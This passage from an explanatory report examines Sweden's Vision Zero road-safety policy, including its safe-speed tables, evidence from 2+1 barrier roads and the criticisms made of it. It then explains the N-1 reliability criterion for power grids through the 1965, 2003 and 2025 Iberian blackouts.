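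The same policy also allowed higher limits on some roads. *Speed management in a new scenario* (Linder, 2019) describes how Sweden changed its limits in 2008 and 2009. It lowered them mainly on two-lane roads with poor safety standards, and raised them to 100 km/h on many 2+1 roads and 120 km/h on the best motorways.

### How cars that brake changed the limits

The 1999 speeds left no allowance for braking. Eugensson, Ivarsson and colleagues, in *Cars Are Driven on Roads, Joint Visions and Modern Technologies* (2011), added one. They worked for Volvo and the Swedish Transport Administration, and calculated a safe travel speed as

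safe travel speed = acceptable impact speed + speed the car loses by braking before impact

In their example, a car slows from 40 km/h to 30 km/h before it hits a pedestrian. For head-on crashes, they proposed making the carmaker responsible for protecting the occupants below 80 km/h and the road authority responsible for keeping oncoming cars apart above that speed.

Rizzi and colleagues revised the speeds again in 2023. Seven road safety experts discussed one type of crash at a time until they agreed, relying mostly on logical deduction rather than crash data. They considered cars built in 2030, which they expect to be the lowest safety standard on Swedish roads by about 2050.

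Their strictest decision was to set the acceptable impact speed for pedestrians at zero, because even a slow car can knock someone down and cause a serious injury. A car may therefore travel only at speeds from which it can stop in time. The group assumed half a second between detection and full braking. On dry asphalt, a car travelling at 40 km/h and decelerating at 8.8 m/s² would stop within about 13 metres and 1.8 seconds. They therefore allowed 40 km/h in mixed urban traffic, provided that nothing blocks the car's view. If a child runs out from behind a parked car, Truong and colleagues estimate that the car has less than half a second, enough to slow by 10 to 15 km/h at most. Rizzi and colleagues therefore recommend 5 to 7 km/h where parked cars hide pedestrians, which rules out 40 km/h on many ordinary city streets.

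The Road Safety Foundation convened a British panel in 2025 that arrived at lower speeds for car traffic. The panel's figures in the table are converted from miles per hour.

| Possible crash | 1999 | 2011 | 2023, for cars built in 2030 | Britain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 km/h | 40 km/h | 40 km/h with a clear view, otherwise 5–7 km/h | 32 km/h, or 16 km/h where there are many pedestrians |
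| Two cars, side-on | 50 km/h | 70 km/h | 60 km/h | 48 km/h |
| Two cars, head-on | 70 km/h | 80 km/h | 80 km/h | 48 km/h |
| Car and heavy vehicle, head-on | not covered | not covered | 50 km/h | 32 km/h |

These lists are not independent. Tingvall helped write the first three, and Johan Strandroth worked on the 2023 list and sat on the British panel.

Heavy vehicles need a separate figure because of their momentum. When two equal cars collide head-on at the same speed, each loses about its own speed. A truck hardly slows when it hits a car, so the car's speed changes by nearly the sum of the two speeds. Rizzi and colleagues think a car's occupants could withstand a change of 60 km/h, so the car and truck can each be travelling at no more than 30 km/h when they collide. If braking takes off 20 km/h before the collision, the speed limit can be 50 km/h. By this reasoning, 80 km/h is too high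 a limit for the many two-lane main roads that carry trucks, unless they have a barrier.

### Is 70 km/h safe in a head-on crash?

American data suggest that it is not. Doecke, Baldock and colleagues (2020), in *Impact speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes*, took impact speeds from the event data recorders of 1,274 vehicles. In head-on crashes, with impact speed defined as half the closing speed of the two vehicles, the risk of serious injury reached 1% at 28 km/h and 10% at 53 km/h. A logistic curve through those two points gives a risk of about 18% at 60 km/h and about 36% at 70 km/h. Rizzi and colleagues accept an impact speed of 60 km/h, but they expect the cars of 2030 to protect people better.

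Other papers sometimes attribute the 53 km/h figure to the group's next study, *Travel speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes* (2021). That study used the speed before the driver reacted and found that the risk in head-on crashes reached 1% at only 17 km/h. Truong and colleagues explain that travel speed predicts the force of a crash less precisely, which makes risk curves based on it flatter. A flatter curve shows more risk at low speeds.

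German data are more favourable to the 1999 figure. Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024), in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, studied belted occupants of modern or well-rated cars, 836 of them in head-on crashes, and put the 10% point at 75 km/h (95% interval 65 to 90). But the German investigators attend only crashes with a suspected injury, so the researchers had to estimate how many crashes without injuries were missing. They extrapolated to lower speeds from the uninjured occupants at higher speeds, where they assumed the records were nearly complete. For head-on crashes, they had only 29 such occupants. Without the estimated crashes, the 10% point would have been 120 km/h.

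The definition of a serious injury makes an even bigger difference. All these figures refer to MAIS3+ injuries. If grade 2 injuries are included, the speed that carries a 10% risk in the German data falls from 75 to 25 km/h. No rural road without a median barrier could meet that standard at a speed near its present one.

The British panel also allowed for differences in weight between cars, because the lighter car's speed can change up to 20% more in a collision than it would if both cars weighed the same. After that adjustment, the studies it considered gave safe head-on speeds from 24 to 63 km/h, and the panel used its judgement to choose 48 km/h.

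### Keeping the boundary conditions true

The higher speeds of 2011 and 2023 depend on more conditions than the 1999 speeds do. The 2023 speeds also require automatic brakes, good grip and a car that prevents its driver from going too fast to stop within the range of its sensors. Rizzi and colleagues concede that others could challenge that last assumption. If ice reduces grip so much that the tyres allow a deceleration of only 2 m/s², the car that stopped within 13 metres from 40 km/h needs about 36 metres.

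The allowance for braking is also optimistic for today's traffic. Rizzi and colleagues subtract 20 km/h from a car's speed before a head-on crash, assuming the car has about a second's warning. The Road Safety Foundation reports that cars in German crashes had slowed by an average of 10 km/h before hitting another car and 6 km/h before hitting a pedestrian. The British panel made no allowance for braking, partly because many of today's cars will still be in use in twenty years.

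Sweden's experience with seat belts shows what can be done when a condition fails. In the mid-1990s, according to Eveby and Håkansson, only 40% of the car occupants who died in Swedish crashes were wearing seat belts. A group from government, research, insurance and industry found that education would achieve little, because most non-wearers already approved of belts. The group instead wrote a specification for an in-car reminder, which Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, later included in its ratings. In a 2008 study, 97.5% of drivers wore belts in cars with a reminder, compared with 85.8% in cars without one.

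Speed is harder to guarantee. Swedish councils rebuild streets so that 85% of vehicles travel below the recommended speed, which still leaves up to 15% above it. Researchers disagree about whether the system should protect drivers who break the rules on purpose. Eugensson and colleagues thought it neither logical nor realistic to aim for zero deaths among people who commit serious violations. Truong and colleagues want a system that protects everyone, even from deliberate risk-taking such as driving on drugs, so they would have cars enforce the speed limit.

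### Rating a road without crash data

With a table of safe speeds, an authority can judge a road by inspecting it. Tingvall and Haworth proposed giving a road the top grade if its traffic moves no faster than the table allows for the crashes its layout makes possible. The imaginary country road falls short on lane separation, because its limit is 90 km/h and cars can collide head-on. It does worse at the crossroads and worst at the bus stop. The authority can identify a remedy for each shortfall and use the volume of traffic to decide which to fix first. Tingvall and Haworth also wanted intermediate grades, so that small improvements would count.

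Roadsides are the hardest part to rate. The Road Safety Foundation found too little evidence to name a safe speed for cars that run off the road, because the outcome depends on what they hit, how far it is from the lane and the angle of impact. Rizzi and colleagues started from a crash test in which a car slides sideways into a pole at 30 km/h, and took that speed as the limit where trees stand at the edge of the road. They reasoned that a few metres of clear ground might let a car lose 30 km/h before impact, which would allow a limit of 60 km/h, and that continuous barriers would allow 100 km/h or more.

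The International Road Assessment Programme has turned this kind of inspection into a star rating. Surveyors film a road and record the curves, lane widths, roadside objects, crossings and other features of each 100-metre section. For each type of crash, a formula multiplies factors for its likelihood given these features, its severity, traffic speed and traffic volume. The sum of these scores determines the section's rating, from one star to five, with separate ratings for car occupants, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. The factors come from research on past crashes, but engineers can rate a road from its design drawings before it is built.

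## What the Safe System has achieved and what its critics say

Sweden's 2+1 roads are the best test of whether designing from human limits saves lives, because researchers tracked the results from the start. Vision Zero as a whole is harder to judge because Sweden changed its roads, speed limits and enforcement while cars were also improving, and other countries made many of the same changes.

### Deaths on 2+1 roads

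The programme began in 1998 and covered about 3,700 km of wide two-lane roads and semi-motorways. VTI, the Swedish road research institute, reported in its 2009 final report, *Evaluation of 2+1 roads with cable barriers*, that almost 100 people a year died on these roads in the 1990s. That was nearly a quarter of all deaths on the national network.

In his report, Carlsson compared the rate of death and serious injury on the rebuilt roads with the normal rate for roads of the same kind without a barrier. iRAP's *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median* gives his results.

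| Road type and speed limit | Reduction in deaths and serious injuries, including junctions | Reduction between junctions |
|---|---|---|
| 2+1 road with barrier, 90 km/h | 63% | 74% |
| 2+1 road with barrier, 110 km/h | 39% | 46% |
| 2+1 semi-motorway with barrier, 90 km/h | 62% | 66% |
| 2+1 semi-motorway with barrier, 110 km/h | 57% | 56% |
| 2+1 road with painted median, 90 km/h | 31% | 39% |

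Paint was about half as effective as a barrier at the same speed limit. Regression to the mean is less of a problem here than in a simple before-and-after study, because Carlsson did not compare each road with its own worst years. But he did have to assume that the rebuilt roads would have been typical of their kind if they had not been rebuilt.

In *Results*, a presentation of the institute's findings, Vadeby puts the fall in deaths alone at 77%, with no major change in the number of injury crashes. Drivers also hit the barriers often. Carlsson counted 0.5 to 0.6 strikes per million vehicle-kilometres, or about 20 a year on a 10 km road with 10,000 vehicles a day. The policy tolerates such collisions if nobody is badly hurt.

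Sweden later put barriers on roads only about 9 metres wide, with overtaking lanes on 15–30% of their length. Vadeby and Björketun (2016), in *Säker framkomlighet*, studied 15 of these roads, about 105 km in total, before and after the change. They counted 70 deaths and serious injuries between junctions before the change and 8 after it, in a period with less than half as much traffic. Their adjustments for traffic and for the general improvement in safety on rural state roads imply that there would have been about 22 in the later period without the barriers.

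Summaries of this study usually report that deaths and serious injuries fell by 50% overall and 63% between junctions. The overall figure is much less certain than it looks, as the 95% confidence intervals in the table show.

| Crash data used | Between junctions | Whole road, leaving out one crash | Whole road, all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2013 | −63% (±27) | −50% (±29) | −28% (±36) |
| To 2014 | −71% (±21) | −62% (±22) | −44% (±28) |

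The missing crash happened at a junction in 2012. It seriously injured six people, and police suspected the driver of drinking. Vadeby and Björketun report the results both with and without it. A single crash with six casualties distorts a small sample, but leaving it out is hard to justify when the policy is meant to prevent serious injuries. With the crash included, the fall to 2013 is small enough to be due to chance. The 2014 data look better, but police reporting was so incomplete that year that the researchers advise caution.

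The result between junctions is more reliable. It was still 63% after correction for regression to the mean, mainly because the roads' earlier injury rate had been close to normal. The roads also became safer even though the speed limit rose from 90 to 100 km/h on 14 of the 15.

Motorcyclists had feared that the cables would injure them. They have reason to worry about any change to the road, since Löfqvist (2019), in *Road safety measures on Swedish roads*, puts their risk of death at more than 18 times that of other road users in vehicles. But Carlsson found that motorcyclists' risks of death and serious injury were 40–50% lower on 2+1 roads with cable barriers. Frith (2020), in *A compendium providing a summary of the current knowledge on the implementation*, a review for New Zealand's transport agency, cites an American comparison that found no significant difference in severe injuries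 between motorcyclists who hit cables and those who hit steel rails. A rider who hits a cable may still be severely injured, but the barrier lowers the overall risk because it also keeps oncoming cars away from riders.

New Zealand's own results are encouraging but harder to interpret. Centennial Highway had no recorded serious crashes in the five years after the authorities installed a barrier. But they had chosen the road for its record of serious head-on crashes, and they cut its speed limit from 100 to 80 km/h when they installed the barrier. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to regression to the mean or lower speeds.

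### How much of Sweden's decline is due to the policy?

Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997, 358 in 2009 (official statistics from Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2009*, 2010) and 223 in 2019. In 2025 its rate of 19 deaths per million people was the lowest in the EU (The Brussels Times, *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps remain*, 2026). That rate amounts to about 200 deaths, more than 60% fewer than in 1997. A small part of the fall is due to Sweden excluding suicides from the official total since 2010.

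Researchers have estimated the effect of some individual measures. Löfqvist credits 2+1 roads with about 50 fewer deaths a year. Vadeby credits the speed limits introduced in 2008 and 2009 with 17 fewer, 14 of them on roads where the limit fell from 90 to 80 km/h. Annual deaths fell by 318 between 1997 and 2019, and these two measures together would account for about a fifth of that drop. Speed cameras cut deaths by a further 30% on the roads that have them.

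Much of the rest probably came from safer cars, greater use of seat belts, better medical care and changes to other roads. These causes are hard to separate from the policy. Swedish officials helped write the specification for seat belt reminders, for example, so Vision Zero was partly responsible for the safer cars. Vadeby and Björketun's adjustment for the general trend allows for a 29% fall in deaths and serious injuries on rural state roads, but some of that fall came from speed cameras and lower speed limits that were part of the policy.

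Comparison with other countries suggests that Sweden would have made much of this progress anyway. It already had one of Europe's lowest death rates in 1997. Deaths across today's EU have fallen by roughly 60% since 2001, about as much as in Sweden, although countries that start with dangerous roads can improve more easily. Since 2019, deaths have fallen by 15% in the EU and by about 10% in Sweden.

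Adopting Vision Zero does not guarantee a low death rate either, though five countries with policies of this kind had rates below the EU average in 2025. Daily Baltic's *Estonia had Europe’s sixth-lowest road death rate in 2025* (2026) gives rates of 19 per million in Norway, 24 in Denmark, and 34 in Finland, Germany and the Netherlands. The EU average was 43.

Norway also shows that a single year proves little. It tied with Sweden in 2025, with a little over 100 deaths. The next summer was among its worst in ten years, according to Statens vegvesen's *En av de verste ulykkessomrene på ti år* (2026). Sundby reported in *Ulykker på veiene* (2026) that 95 people had died by 1 October, the highest number in a decade.

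### Cities that changed their streets and cities that mainly adopted the goal

Putting up a new speed limit sign slows traffic much less than rebuilding the street does. Vadeby found that when Swedish towns lowered their limits, average speeds fell by only 2 to 3 km/h from 43 km/h. Löfqvist describes a bus stop where engineers narrowed the road into an hourglass shape and the average speed fell from 51 to 40 km/h. If cars hit pedestrians at those average speeds, the risk of death would fall by about a fifth with the new signs and about three fifths with the narrowed road, according to the German risk curve.

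Signs can still do a lot of good if they cover a whole country. In September 2023, Wales cut the default limit on built-up streets from 30 to 20 mph (48 to 32 km/h). Average speeds on the main roads that officials monitored fell by only about 4 mph, but the new limit applied to thousands of streets at once. In the first year, police recorded roughly a quarter fewer casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads than in the year before.

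Helsinki has spent years redesigning its streets, and more than half of them have a 30 km/h limit. The city had no traffic deaths in the twelve months to July 2025. At Finland's national rate, a city of its size would have about 23 a year, although cities usually have lower rates than the countryside. Some risk may remain, since a city that averages three deaths a year still has a 5% chance of a year with none, by the Poisson formula.

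American cities have had mixed results. New York adopted Vision Zero in 2014, lowered its default speed limit to 25 mph (40 km/h) and redesigned many streets. Traffic deaths fell from about 300 in 2013 to just over 200 in 2018, then rose again during the pandemic. Los Angeles adopted the goal in 2015 and planned to reach zero by 2025, but left most of its wide, fast streets as they were. Deaths there rose from fewer than 200 in 2015 to more than 300 a year in 2022–24.

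Part of that rise reflected a national increase, so it does not show that the policy made Los Angeles more dangerous. Recent reports of progress from American cities call for the same caution, because deaths fell by 2.5% across the country in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The contrast between the two cities still fits the Swedish evidence that deaths fell where engineers put up barriers or slowed traffic.

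### Is zero a sensible goal?

When the Swedish government asked for comments on Vision Zero in the 1990s, the county council of Jämtland and the municipality of Täby called it unrealistic because of its cost. Researchers interviewed 20 local politicians in 2005, and most of them thought the goal was important but impossible to reach. Morgan, who criticised the Australian version in a 2018 book, estimated that 25–30% of fatal and serious crashes would remain even with automatic braking and lower urban limits. He cited no published details of the case studies behind that figure.

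Supporters reply that a goal is useful if people can get closer to it. Police forces treat every killing as one too many, and workplace inspectors do the same with fatal accidents, rather than aiming for an economically ideal number. They then accept compromises because their budgets are limited. With unemployment, governments usually compromise first and set a target they think they can reach. Vision Zero moved road deaths from this approach to the one used for killings and workplace deaths.

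Critics also worry that an impossible goal will discourage the people who have to pursue it. Psychologists have found that harder goals generally produce more effort, until the goal is so far out of reach that people give up. There is no good evidence that road authorities have reached that point. Sweden set no date for reaching zero deaths and worked towards interim targets, including no more than 220 deaths in 2020, which it had nearly met a year early. Los Angeles promised zero within ten years and visibly failed. The objection is therefore stronger against a deadline set without a plan for meeting it than against the goal itself.

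### Would the money save more lives elsewhere?

Elvik argued in 1999 that eliminating traffic deaths could cost so much that it would increase deaths overall. Richer people tend to live longer, so he reasoned that expensive safety measures would lower incomes and so increase deaths from other causes. In 2003 he added that Sweden and Norway would improve road safety more if they chose measures by cost-benefit analysis.

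The argument about income is weak, because money spent on a barrier is also income for the people who build it, and longevity depends on much besides average income, including how equally a society shares it. But Elvik's simpler point does not depend on that argument. Money that a road authority spends on one road is not available for another road or for an ambulance service.

Supporters answer that Vision Zero never gave safety absolute priority, since a government that did so would have to stop all traffic immediately. They accept compromises but regard them as temporary. Tingvall wrote in 1997 that an authority must always take an opportunity to save life, unless a more cost-effective action would bring the same safety benefit. His rule therefore allows an authority to compare the costs of safety measures, but not to trade lives for shorter journeys.

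Sweden still trades some safety for faster travel, despite Vision Zero. Vadeby found that serious injuries rose by 15 a year on the motorways where the limit was raised to 120 km/h. The government may call this a temporary compromise, but it still needs a way to decide which compromises to accept, which Vision Zero does not provide.

Both approaches support the best measures. Löfqvist's figures imply that about 2,900 km of 2+1 roads cost around £1.2 billion to build. If these roads prevent 50 deaths a year for 30 years, construction and extra maintenance come to a little under £900,000 per death avoided. This figure is undiscounted and leaves out any serious injuries prevented. New Zealand's official value for preventing a death was NZ$4.53 million in 2019, or more than £2 million. iRAP forecasts that such barriers in south-east Europe would bring benefits worth three to six times their cost.

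On a road with a tenth of the traffic, the same barrier might cost about £9 million per death avoided. A cost-benefit analyst would probably reject it. Strict Vision Zero would still require some remedy, but a lower speed limit could be cheaper. Costs also depend on the alternatives. Ireland had no serious crashes on its 2+1 roads during the pilot, but dropped the design after an economic analysis favoured four-lane roads.

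### Is it paternalistic?

The Swedish critic Ekelund argued in 1999 that people should be free to travel without seat belts or helmets. Elvebakk, a Norwegian researcher, objected in 2015 to technology that enforces the rules. A drunk driver can break a legal ban and risk the penalty, but cannot start a car fitted with an alcohol interlock.

The usual reply is that drunk drivers and speeders endanger other people, so stopping them is not paternalism. This is convincing for speed limiters and for alcohol interlocks, which 97% of Sweden's public transport buses had by 2017. It is less convincing for seat belt interlocks, because the driver gets most of the benefit. Supporters of seat belt interlocks have to defend some paternalism openly, perhaps by arguing that most people who forget their belts would want the reminder. The paternalism objection hardly applies to median barriers and roundabouts,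 which protect people without requiring much of them.

Ekelund also expected people to become more careless if the state took over responsibility for their safety. There is some sign of this on 2+1 roads with a 90 km/h limit, where Vadeby reports that average car speeds rose by about 2 km/h. The increase was far too small to cancel the barrier's benefit. Carelessness may be a greater danger with systems that take over part of the driving, because a driver who relies on automatic braking may stop paying attention.

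### Who gets the safer roads?

In New York, the complaints about fairness concern policing as much as engineering. Do Lee, who studied the city's delivery cyclists, counted 923 electric bikes that police confiscated in 2017 and nearly 1,800 court summonses for riders, mostly immigrant delivery workers. He found no good evidence that these riders were causing many serious injuries. *Equity and Social Justice considerations in road safety work* (Abebe, Belin and Edvardsson Björnberg, 2024) draws on the city's policy documents and interviews with 12 people involved in road safety there. The researchers found problems in how the city distributed safety measures and consulted communities, and in how enforcement affected poorer residents.

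Supporters can fairly reply that fining cyclists for minor offences has little to do with Vision Zero, which puts the main responsibility on designers. But a city can adopt the name and still rely on the police, especially if enforcement is cheaper than rebuilding streets. Even the Swedish government declined a proposal to make designers legally responsible. Designers therefore usually face no penalties when a city neglects its streets, while road users still do.

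Road safety is also unequal within Sweden. M Sverige, a motorists' association, points out that the risk of death per kilometre driven is much higher on narrow roads with low speed limits than on wide, divided roads with high limits. Narrow roads are common in the counties with the highest death rates. An authority that puts barriers only where traffic is heavy will save more lives for its money, but people in thinly populated areas will keep driving on the more dangerous roads. Cost-benefit analysis does not solve this problem and may make it worse.

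### Do planners still need crash data?

New York's version of Vision Zero relies heavily on crash records. The city uses data on pedestrian deaths and serious injuries to choose "priority" streets, junctions and areas. Abebe and colleagues report that officials consider this fairer because it directs money to the places in greatest need. Critics can reasonably ask whether this policy goes beyond treating black spots, the places where crashes have been concentrated.

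Crash records also miss some dangers. The psychologist James Reason warned that luck can keep a badly protected organisation free of disaster for years, and that a serious accident can still happen in a well-protected one. A nuclear plant with few workplace injuries may still be at risk of a meltdown, because preventing injuries and preventing meltdowns take different precautions. Road traffic has fewer hidden dangers, since it kills people every year in familiar ways, but an authority would not learn from past crashes that a tunnel might catch fire or a bridge might collapse.

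Sweden's barrier programme used crash data in a more limited way. In the mid-1990s, according to Löfqvist, about 400 people a year died on roughly 100,000 km of public roads. Almost 100 of those deaths were on the 3,700 km of wide roads that Sweden chose for barriers, about nine times as many per kilometre as on the rest of the network. That was enough to show which type of road to rebuild first. The records of individual stretches were much less useful, because an average 10 km stretch had a death only about once every four years. iRAP says the authorities rebuilt one such stretch, at Vanneberga in southern Sweden, as part of this wider programme and not simply because of recent crashes there.

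## Power grids built to survive the loss of any one part

Power engineers cannot stop lightning, falling trees or worn-out machinery from disabling parts of a grid. They therefore run the grid so that if any one part fails, the others can take over without exceeding their own limits. Engineers call this rule the N-1 criterion because a grid with N components must keep working with one missing. They can check whether the grid would survive the loss of a line that has never failed, much as a road engineer can rate the safety of a junction where nobody has crashed.

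### Why two lines may carry only as much as one

Suppose two parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, supply a city. Together they could carry 200 MW, but if one failed, its share would shift to the other almost instantly, so operators may send only 100 MW. With three such lines they may send 200 MW, and with ten, 900 MW. The capacity held in reserve therefore falls from half the total with two lines to a tenth with ten.

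Real lines are rarely equal, and more power flows along parallel paths with lower impedance, or opposition to alternating current, whether or not they have spare capacity. Suppose lines A, B and C are each rated at 100 MW, but C is longer and has twice the impedance of the others. If A fails, B takes two thirds of the flow and C takes one third. B then reaches its rating when the total is 150 MW, so the three lines together may carry no more than that. At this limit, A and B each carry 60 MW in normal operation and C carries 30 MW, all well below their ratings.

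After a failure, the operators have to restore the margin. If the city is drawing 200 MW over three equal lines and one fails, the other two are at their 100 MW ratings, and a second failure would overload the last line. The operators must cut the total flow to 100 MW, usually by raising output at power plants near the city and lowering it at distant ones. If there are no plants nearby, they may have to cut off some customers.

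Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a grid on which everything is working normally is still in an "alert state" if one failure on the operator's list would breach a limit. The draft European code, quoted in the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, required operators to restore N-1, the ability to withstand the loss of any one part, "as soon as reasonably practicable". North American operators have at most 30 minutes for the most critical limits.

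### Heat, voltage and stability

The heat produced in a line rises with the square of the current, so 10% more current produces 21% more heat. Hot metal expands, and the line may sag into a tree. Because the metal takes some minutes to heat up, many lines also have a higher emergency rating for short periods. If each of the city's two lines could carry 120 MW for 15 minutes, operators could send the city 120 MW in normal times, provided they could cut the flow to 100 MW within 15 minutes of a failure. The ratings also depend on conditions such as air temperature and wind.

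Voltage has to stay within a range because too little stalls motors and too much damages insulation. Operators control it mainly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply it and heavily loaded lines absorb it, so sending less power down a line can raise the voltage.

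The third limit is stability. All the generators on a connected alternating-current grid must turn in step. The power that a line can transfer between them is

P = (V₁V₂ / X) sin δ

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its two ends, X is its reactance (the main part of its impedance) and δ is the angle by which one voltage leads the other. Since sin δ cannot exceed 1, the maximum is V₁V₂/X. If one of two identical lines fails, X doubles and the maximum halves. A route that was carrying 60% of the old maximum would then need to carry 120% of the new one, which is impossible, and the generators at its two ends would fall out of step within seconds.

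A power grid has a tipping point at which it loses stability, whereas a pedestrian's risk of injury rises gradually with vehicle speed. Protective relays, which measure current or voltage and open a switch when the reading passes a set value, add other tipping points. A small change in load can therefore take a whole line or power plant out of service.

### Simulating each loss

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. One of them, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001), requires planners to assess their grids every year. They model peak demand one or two years ahead and five years ahead, as well as a period of low demand. They then remove components in simulation, simulate how the relays respond, and check whether the rest of the grid stays stable and within its limits. They must also vary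 assumptions such as the demand forecast. According to Texas RE's *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (2024), the current version has been enforceable since July 2023.

The standard is stricter about single failures than about combinations.

| What fails | May planners rely on cutting off other customers? |
|---|---|
| One generator, line or transformer | No, with narrow exceptions |
| One generator, then another component after operators have adjusted the grid | No, with narrow exceptions |
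| One line or transformer, then another after operators have adjusted the grid | Yes |
| Two lines on the same towers at once | Yes |
| A whole substation, every line in a corridor, or several plants in a wildfire or cyberattack | Planners need only study the effects and possible remedies |

"Other customers" means those still connected after the failure, since a factory whose only line fails will lose power in any case. If a simulation of anything in the first four rows breaks the rules, the planner must write a plan to correct the problem, for example by building a line or changing a relay. For the last row, the planner doesn't have to build anything, even if the simulation shows a blackout.

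Planners concentrate on single losses partly because combinations of failures are too numerous to study in detail, and withstanding them all would cost too much. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single failures, about 50 million possible pairs and about 167 billion possible groups of three.

### The blackouts of 1965 and 2003

On 9 November 1965, a relay at a power station near Niagara Falls disconnected one of five lines carrying power towards Toronto. The line was working properly, but engineers had set the relay two years earlier to act at about 375 MW, well below what the line could carry, and the operators did not know this. The line's load shifted to the other four, which disconnected within about three seconds. The power they had carried surged into New York State, and about 30 million people in Canada and the United States lost electricity.

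Many utilities already planned for the loss of a line or generator, but they had no common rule. Utilities in the north-east formed a council that wrote shared criteria, and the industry founded NERC in 1968. NERC's rules remained voluntary for almost four decades.

The next major North American blackout, on 14 August 2003, affected about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, where the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy had stopped working. Just after 3 p.m. a high-voltage line carrying less than half its rated load touched a tree that the utility had let grow too tall. FirstEnergy's operators did not realise that the grid could no longer withstand another failure. Two more lines sagged into trees over the next 40 minutes. Soon after 4 p.m. a relay disconnected another line because its heavy current and low voltage resembled a short circuit, and the failure spread across eight states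 and Ontario within minutes.

The joint American and Canadian investigation found that FirstEnergy had broken the existing rule by not restoring a safe margin within 30 minutes of the first line's failure. Congress responded in 2005 with a law that made reliability standards mandatory, and regulators began to enforce them in 2007.

The N-1 criterion was therefore only partly a response to accidents. The reasoning behind it comes from physics and would hold even if no blackout had ever occurred. But utilities agreed on shared rules only after one major blackout, and those rules gained legal force only after another. Planners also use accidents to extend the list of failures they consider. NERC's list of extreme events ends with an open category for other events based on "operating experience".

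### Failures that arrive together

N-1 gives good protection if failures are independent and operators have time to adjust between them. Suppose each of two lines has a 1% chance of failing during a storm season. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. If the lines share a row of towers that has a 0.2% chance of falling, the chance of losing both is at least 0.2%, which is 20 times as high.

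Extreme weather can disable far more than two components. In February 2021, cold froze power plants and gas equipment across Texas, and the grid operator had to cut demand by up to 20,000 MW. No rule about single failures could have prevented those cuts. NERC has since written a separate standard, TPL-008-1, for extreme heat and cold. *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025) describes it as filling a gap in the existing planning standard.

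Protective equipment can also have hidden faults. A relay with the wrong setting may do no harm for years, until an unusual flow reaches that setting when the grid is already under stress. In 1965, an engineer simulating the loss of one line could have concluded that it was harmless by using the true capacity of the other four lines instead of their relay settings. NERC now requires planners to simulate short circuits in which certain parts of the protection system also fail.

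### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people were without electricity, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the collapse to several interacting factors and calls it the first blackout to spread through excessive voltage.

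Power flows on the Spanish grid had been oscillating that morning. Operators reduced exports to France and connected more lines, which damped the oscillations but raised the voltage because each line carried less power. The grid had few ways to lower the voltage quickly. Absorbing reactive power lowers voltage, but wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. Staff had to manually switch on the grid's shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, and only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32.

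At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in five provinces a second after that. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage at the plants that remained. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic systems in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers to match the falling supply. This could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage, and it can raise the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines.

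Spain's grid had little or no margin between normal operation and disconnection. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Meyer-Tien reports in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that Spanish generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. A plant could therefore disconnect to protect itself at the highest voltage the operator allowed, or about 1% above it.

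On paper, the grid met the N-1 criterion before the blackout. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), summarising the panel's earlier factual report, says that regional planners had found no violations. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) says the system was within its limits until 12:03 and that later events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". Red Eléctrica operates the Spanish grid, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It blames plants that disconnected too early or failed to control voltage.

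EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) is less favourable to the operator. It found that voltages at several places had risen into the emergency range during the morning, and that fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025. EPRI, an American research institute, wrote the review for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own Spanish power plants and so have a stake in its findings. Spain's government blamed both the operator and the power companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025).

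Part of the disagreement is about how to count failures. Red Eléctrica treats the disconnections as separate events, which together would exceed what N-1 covers. But if the loss in Granada raised the voltage enough to disconnect the other plants, then one failure brought down the grid, and the grid no longer met N-1 at 12:32, whatever the planning studies had shown. The panel's account of a cascade supports this reading but does not prove it, because missing fault records left some of the disconnections unexplained, as WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) notes.

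The planning studies also assumed that every plant would control voltage as the rules required, and an N-1 study is reliable only if such assumptions hold. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) proposes a test that includes the voltages at which plants disconnect, so that operators could detect the danger while voltages still pass the ordinary checks. American planners might need a similar test, because NERC tells them to simulate any disconnections that automatic equipment would make, but its specific instructions on generators mention only low voltage.

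### Should the rule consider how likely each failure is?

The N-1 rule treats a line that fails every winter the same as one that has not failed in 50 years, and a failure that would black out a village the same as one that would black out a capital. Critics argue that operators therefore spend too much on unlikely failures and too little on likely combinations of failures.

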